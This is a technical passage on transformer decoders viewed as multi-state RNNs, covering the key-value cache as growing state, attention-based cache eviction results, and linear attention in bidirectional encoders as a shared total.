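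A causal decoder can still fit the equations of a recurrent network if its state may grow. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, treat the key-value cache as that state:

cache_t = cache_(t−1) with the new pair (k_t, v_t) added

Each layer takes in the current token's vector and the old cache, and produces a new vector and a larger cache. On this description a decoder also has something that lasts through the text, but because the cache grows, old contents don't have to be removed to fit new ones. Calling the cache one state doesn't make it one workspace either, for the same reason that the two calculators in a box aren't one calculator.

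Oren and colleagues note that their argument applies equally to programs that keep no cache. Such a program recalculates the vectors for "The", "bank" and "was" each time it adds a word. Its output is the same, but only the text lasts from one step to the next. If we count physical stores, turning off the cache removes a lasting one, even though the only difference a user could notice is slower replies.

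The cache can also have a fixed limit. Oren and colleagues imposed one on trained decoders by removing the token that received the least attention whenever a layer's cache was full. With room for 512 tokens instead of 4,096, the decoders predicted the text of books with close to the same error as the full models. Answering questions about research papers needed about half the full cache. In story writing, GPT-4 rated the full model's story better in 47% of comparisons when the limited model kept 256 tokens, and in 6% when it kept 1,024. Tokens in these decoders do compete for space, and the current query determines which one is removed. But this happens separately in each layer, so different layers can keep different tokens.

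### Bidirectional attention and a single total

Full bidirectional attention can't run as one left-to-right update, with or without a softmax. The output at "bank" depends on "muddy", and a left-to-right process would have to produce that output before reaching "muddy". Bidirectional state-space models handle this with a second state that runs right to left.

If an encoder has no softmax, though, a program can also run it by going through the text once to add up every key combined with its value, then applying each position's query to that total. This works because, with no mask and no fading, the total is the same for every position. If the values are 1, 2 and 3 and every key is 1, the total is 6, so queries of 1, 2 and 0.5 give outputs of 6, 12 and 3.

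This follows from the algebra of linear attention, though nobody seems to have proposed it as a workspace. It is closer to a single shared store than anything in BERT, because each layer has one fixed-size total, built from the whole text and available to every position. Real queries and keys are lists of numbers, so different positions could still draw different content from the total. If the program compares queries with keys first, it never forms the total.
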